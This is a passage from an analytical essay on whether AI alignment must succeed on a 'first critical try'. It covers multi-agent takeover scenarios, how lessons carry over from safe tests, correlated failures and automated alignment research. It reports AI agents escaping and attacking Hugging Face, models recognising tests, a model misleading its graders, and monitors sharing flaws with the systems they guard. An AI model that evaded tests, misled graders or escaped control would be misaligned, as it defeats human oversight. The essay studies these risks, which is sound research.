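People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which engineers prepared for in safer conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. He thinks the central worry about AI is that developers will not be able to prepare this way. That claim is separate from the claim that they have only one critical try, and it needs its own evidence.

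Optimists can take this too far, because engineers can be wrong about whether their plans are good enough. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, a reply from a more hopeful writer, correctly observes that engineers do not have to build the same bridge a hundred times if the plans are good enough. But the designers of the Dee and Tacoma Narrows bridges, both of which collapsed, thought their plans were good enough.

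Carlsmith then asks whether a critical try has to happen, meaning the first time AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four situations in which they could.

| Who could take over | Carlsmith's view of whether people can avoid this |
|---|---|
| One AI agent acting alone | Yes, if everyone else stays strong enough relative to each agent |
| Several agents acting together | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
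| Several agents seeking power separately within a short time | Harder still, because keeping the agents from coordinating does not prevent it |
| Several agents seeking power separately over a long time | Easier than over a short time, because people can notice and correct each attempt |

He thinks people should aim never to let a single AI system become able to take over the world, so that the failure of any one system is survivable, much as containment did for recombinant DNA. But using AI systems to guard one another may only replace one kind of critical try with another. If every guard could join the system it guards, people depend on the guards choosing not to. Keeping agents from coordinating is already difficult, as OpenAI found in July.

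Carlsmith also warns that developers may not know when a critical try is happening, and that there may be more than one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post calculated that if each of two independent critical tries has a one in three chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is more than half (1 − (2/3)², or about 56 per cent).

Over a long series of tries, survival depends on how quickly the risk of each try falls. Suppose the nth try has a 1/(n + 1) chance of ending in disaster, if people have survived until then. The risk falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, but the chance of surviving all of the first n tries is also 1/(n + 1), so it shrinks towards zero. If the risk of each try is 1/(n + 1)² instead, the chance of surviving never drops below one half. Developers therefore need either safety that improves faster than new dangers arrive or an alignment method that keeps working for every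 later system.

### How to measure transfer

The dispute is therefore about how far lessons from safe tests or weaker systems hold for the dangerous case. A workshop exercise in *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* shows the problem on a small scale. Participants have to predict where a metal ball will land after it rolls down a toy ramp and off the edge, and place a cup there to catch it. They may measure anything, roll the ball down the ramp and stop it at the bottom, or throw it through the air, but they get only one complete run.

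If the ball leaves the ramp horizontally, it lands v√(2h/g) away, where v is its speed, h the height of the drop and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres a second from a height of 0.8 metres, it lands about 81 centimetres away. If the participants measured the speed 5 per cent too high, they would place the cup 4 centimetres too far away, and the ball would miss a cup 7 centimetres wide. They have a reliable theory and can test each part, but they still have to be right about how the parts fit together.

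Earlier engineers had mixed results when they used tests to predict failures in real structures. Fairbairn learned from model tubes how a full-size bridge would fail, but the Comet's test section far outlasted the aircraft in service. Tests predicted failures well when they preserved whatever caused them, and engineers did not always know in advance what that was.

An AI may recognise that it is being tested, which is a difficulty none of those engineers faced. The commenter who calculated the chance of surviving two tries gives the example of a space capsule with a software setting that is on during every test and off only when astronauts are aboard. If that setting affects other parts of the software in ways nobody understands, no number of successful tests will show what happens with a crew. OpenAI's agents already reasoned in detail about how their test worked, although they were wrong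 about the scorer.

Researchers could measure how well safety knowledge transfers between systems that are both safe to study. Before a developer trains a new model, the researchers would write down which failures they expect and which existing remedies they think will still work, using only evidence from older models. They would then test the new model and count the failures they had missed and the remedies that had stopped working. They could repeat this across gaps of one, two and three generations. Christiano's optimism would look more reasonable if the predictions were nearly as good across three generations as across one, and Yudkowsky's pessimism would look more reasonable if they got much worse.

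Researchers would also need to test the difference that worries Yudkowsky most, by giving a model what looks like a real opportunity to escape or seize control, in conditions where it could do no harm. The result would mean little unless they also knew how often the model recognised such tests.

Even perfect results would leave considerable doubt. By the 3/n rule, if 60 remedies in a row worked on the next model, researchers could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than one in 20 would fail. In the earlier calculation, a failure rate of one in 20 left a 36 per cent chance of solving every problem. No safe experiment can include a system that could kill everyone, so the last step will always need theory or extrapolation. LA-602 used pessimistic assumptions to cover a similar gap, but alignment researchers don't yet have the theory to calculate such a safety margin.

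OpenAI's incidents give a little evidence about how well lessons transfer. Between July and September, the company's lessons about detecting escapes transferred better than its lessons about preventing them.

The same commenter suggests that developers could make a future critical try less dangerous by first testing similar systems under very realistic conditions, and by adding monitors and other safeguards so that one failure is no longer a catastrophe. Both are good engineering practice, but a flaw shared by many copies of one AI model could disable both the system and its monitors, much as volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a 747.

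### Many failures in a short time

Learning may depend more on how many failures people study than on how many years pass. A developer can run tens of thousands of agents in a single test and record everything they write. Airline investigators have to wait for accidents, and Haunschild and Sullivan's study covered only 1,346 accidents and incidents over 15 years. If the number of failures matters more than time, alignment researchers could learn as much in months as aviation did in decades.

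But failures of the same model are not independent. When about 700 copies of OpenAI's models joined the attack on Hugging Face, investigators learned about a single incident. Statistically, n failures with a correlation of r between them carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. So 700 failures are equivalent to about 10 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and only about 2 if it is 0.5. Similarly, Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines seemed to learn more from varied accidents than from many similar ones.

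Lessons also lose value when designs change. Jetliners became reliable partly because manufacturers kept designs stable for decades. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. AI is more stable than that figure suggests, because a new leader may come from a different company and use much the same methods as the model it replaces. Researchers can still apply what they know about those methods, but they cannot assume that a particular model's habits will carry over, and such habits caused much of the trouble in July.

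The earlier cases took very different lengths of time to move from a new danger to an important safeguard.

| Field | Start | Safeguard | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | First deadly American explosion, 1816 | Effective federal law, 1852 | 36 |
| Nuclear weapons | First test, 1945 | Separate numerical limits for normal use and accidents, 1968 | 23 |
| Recombinant DNA | Berg's proposed experiment, 1971 | Federal guidelines, 1976 | 5 |
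| Jet airliner cabins | Comet enters service, 1952 | British rule on fatigue tests, 1956 | 4 |

Other starting points would give other figures, but the contrast is large. In the two quick cases, it helped that people could test the danger directly, by putting a Comet in a water tank or feeding bacteria to volunteers, and that they drew on decades of earlier research. Alignment researchers can test models quickly, but they have much less theory to draw on than people had in either case.

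In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slowing AI development to gain an extra year or two, which is much longer than seven weeks but much shorter than 36 years. The value of that time would depend on how developers used it, and they might gain almost nothing if they spent it training more new models. They could instead run many experiments on a stable set of models, build better monitors and let outsiders check the results. They would be less likely to produce a new theory of how AI systems form their goals, or to get effective laws passed in several countries.

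### Using AI to do alignment research

AI systems could shorten the time research takes by doing some of it. Christiano expected AI to become useful for alignment before it became catastrophically dangerous, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research in general, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He acknowledged that AI systems might still fail to solve alignment, just as people had.

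His argument is a good answer to the assumption that AI will speed up only the dangerous work. But if AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment researchers are no better able to keep up with developers. They gain only if AI helps them more than it helps developers, or if developers hold back.

Some work will also remain slow. If AI can do 90 per cent of a research project 100 times faster, but people must do the other 10 per cent at their usual speed, the whole project goes only about nine times faster (1/(0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2). The slow part might include checking results, getting companies to agree, or watching how a system behaves over months of use.

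People also have to judge whether the AI's research is right. Christiano argues that in almost every field, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. This argument is strong where errors soon become obvious, as when a program crashes. But a flawed alignment method might pass every test on weak systems and fail only on a powerful one. People would struggle to detect such a flaw, and an AI trying to mislead them would have reason to hide it. OpenAI found in November that one of its models had tried to mislead the AI systems grading its work, although that does not show that the model would sabotage research.

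Handing safety work to AI systems may therefore itself be a critical try. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, the commenter who called the dispute quantitative said that most hopes for alignment now depend on handing this work to systems that will do it well, without earlier systems taking over first. Marks likewise expected the dangerous period to last a limited number of rounds, ending either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AI systems that can manage what follows. If each generation of AI builds the next, an alignment failure in one could spread to all its successors.

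Another commenter there worried more about the people in charge than about the AI's abilities. In several war games at the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, the AI systems told their companies that they could not reliably align the next models and needed more time. The players acting as chief executives refused because competitors would overtake them. People playing a game may behave differently from real executives, so this is weak evidence of what would happen. But something similar happened at TEPCO, which had a warning from its own engineers and built no defences for three years.

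Automated research is therefore most promising where people can check the results quickly, such as in building better tests or finding security flaws. OpenAI's agents found such flaws when they attacked the company's defences. Automated research is a weaker basis for trusting a new theory of alignment on a critical try.

### Slow adoption and ordinary learning

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions adopt new technology much more slowly than inventors develop it. Slow adoption would give hospitals, banks and power companies time to try AI on limited tasks, learn how it fails, and demand better evidence before relying on it for anything more dangerous.

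The history of aviation partly supports them, since airlines and regulators learned a great deal while air travel was still growing. Slow adoption would also make it harder for AI systems to gain control of important services before people understood the systems. Christiano disagreed about the pace, and in 2022 he expected the world to be transformed within years rather than decades of an AI first having a large effect on it, with a real chance that it would take only months.

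A more serious difficulty is that an AI can be dangerous without spreading through the economy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in OpenAI's own tests. Developers are usually the first to run their most capable systems, and they may give those systems access to valuable computers and to the work of building the next models. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack did limited harm and led to better safeguards, which is how ordinary learning is supposed to work. They would be right about July, but they would be assuming that the first serious failure inside a developer will also be small enough to survive.
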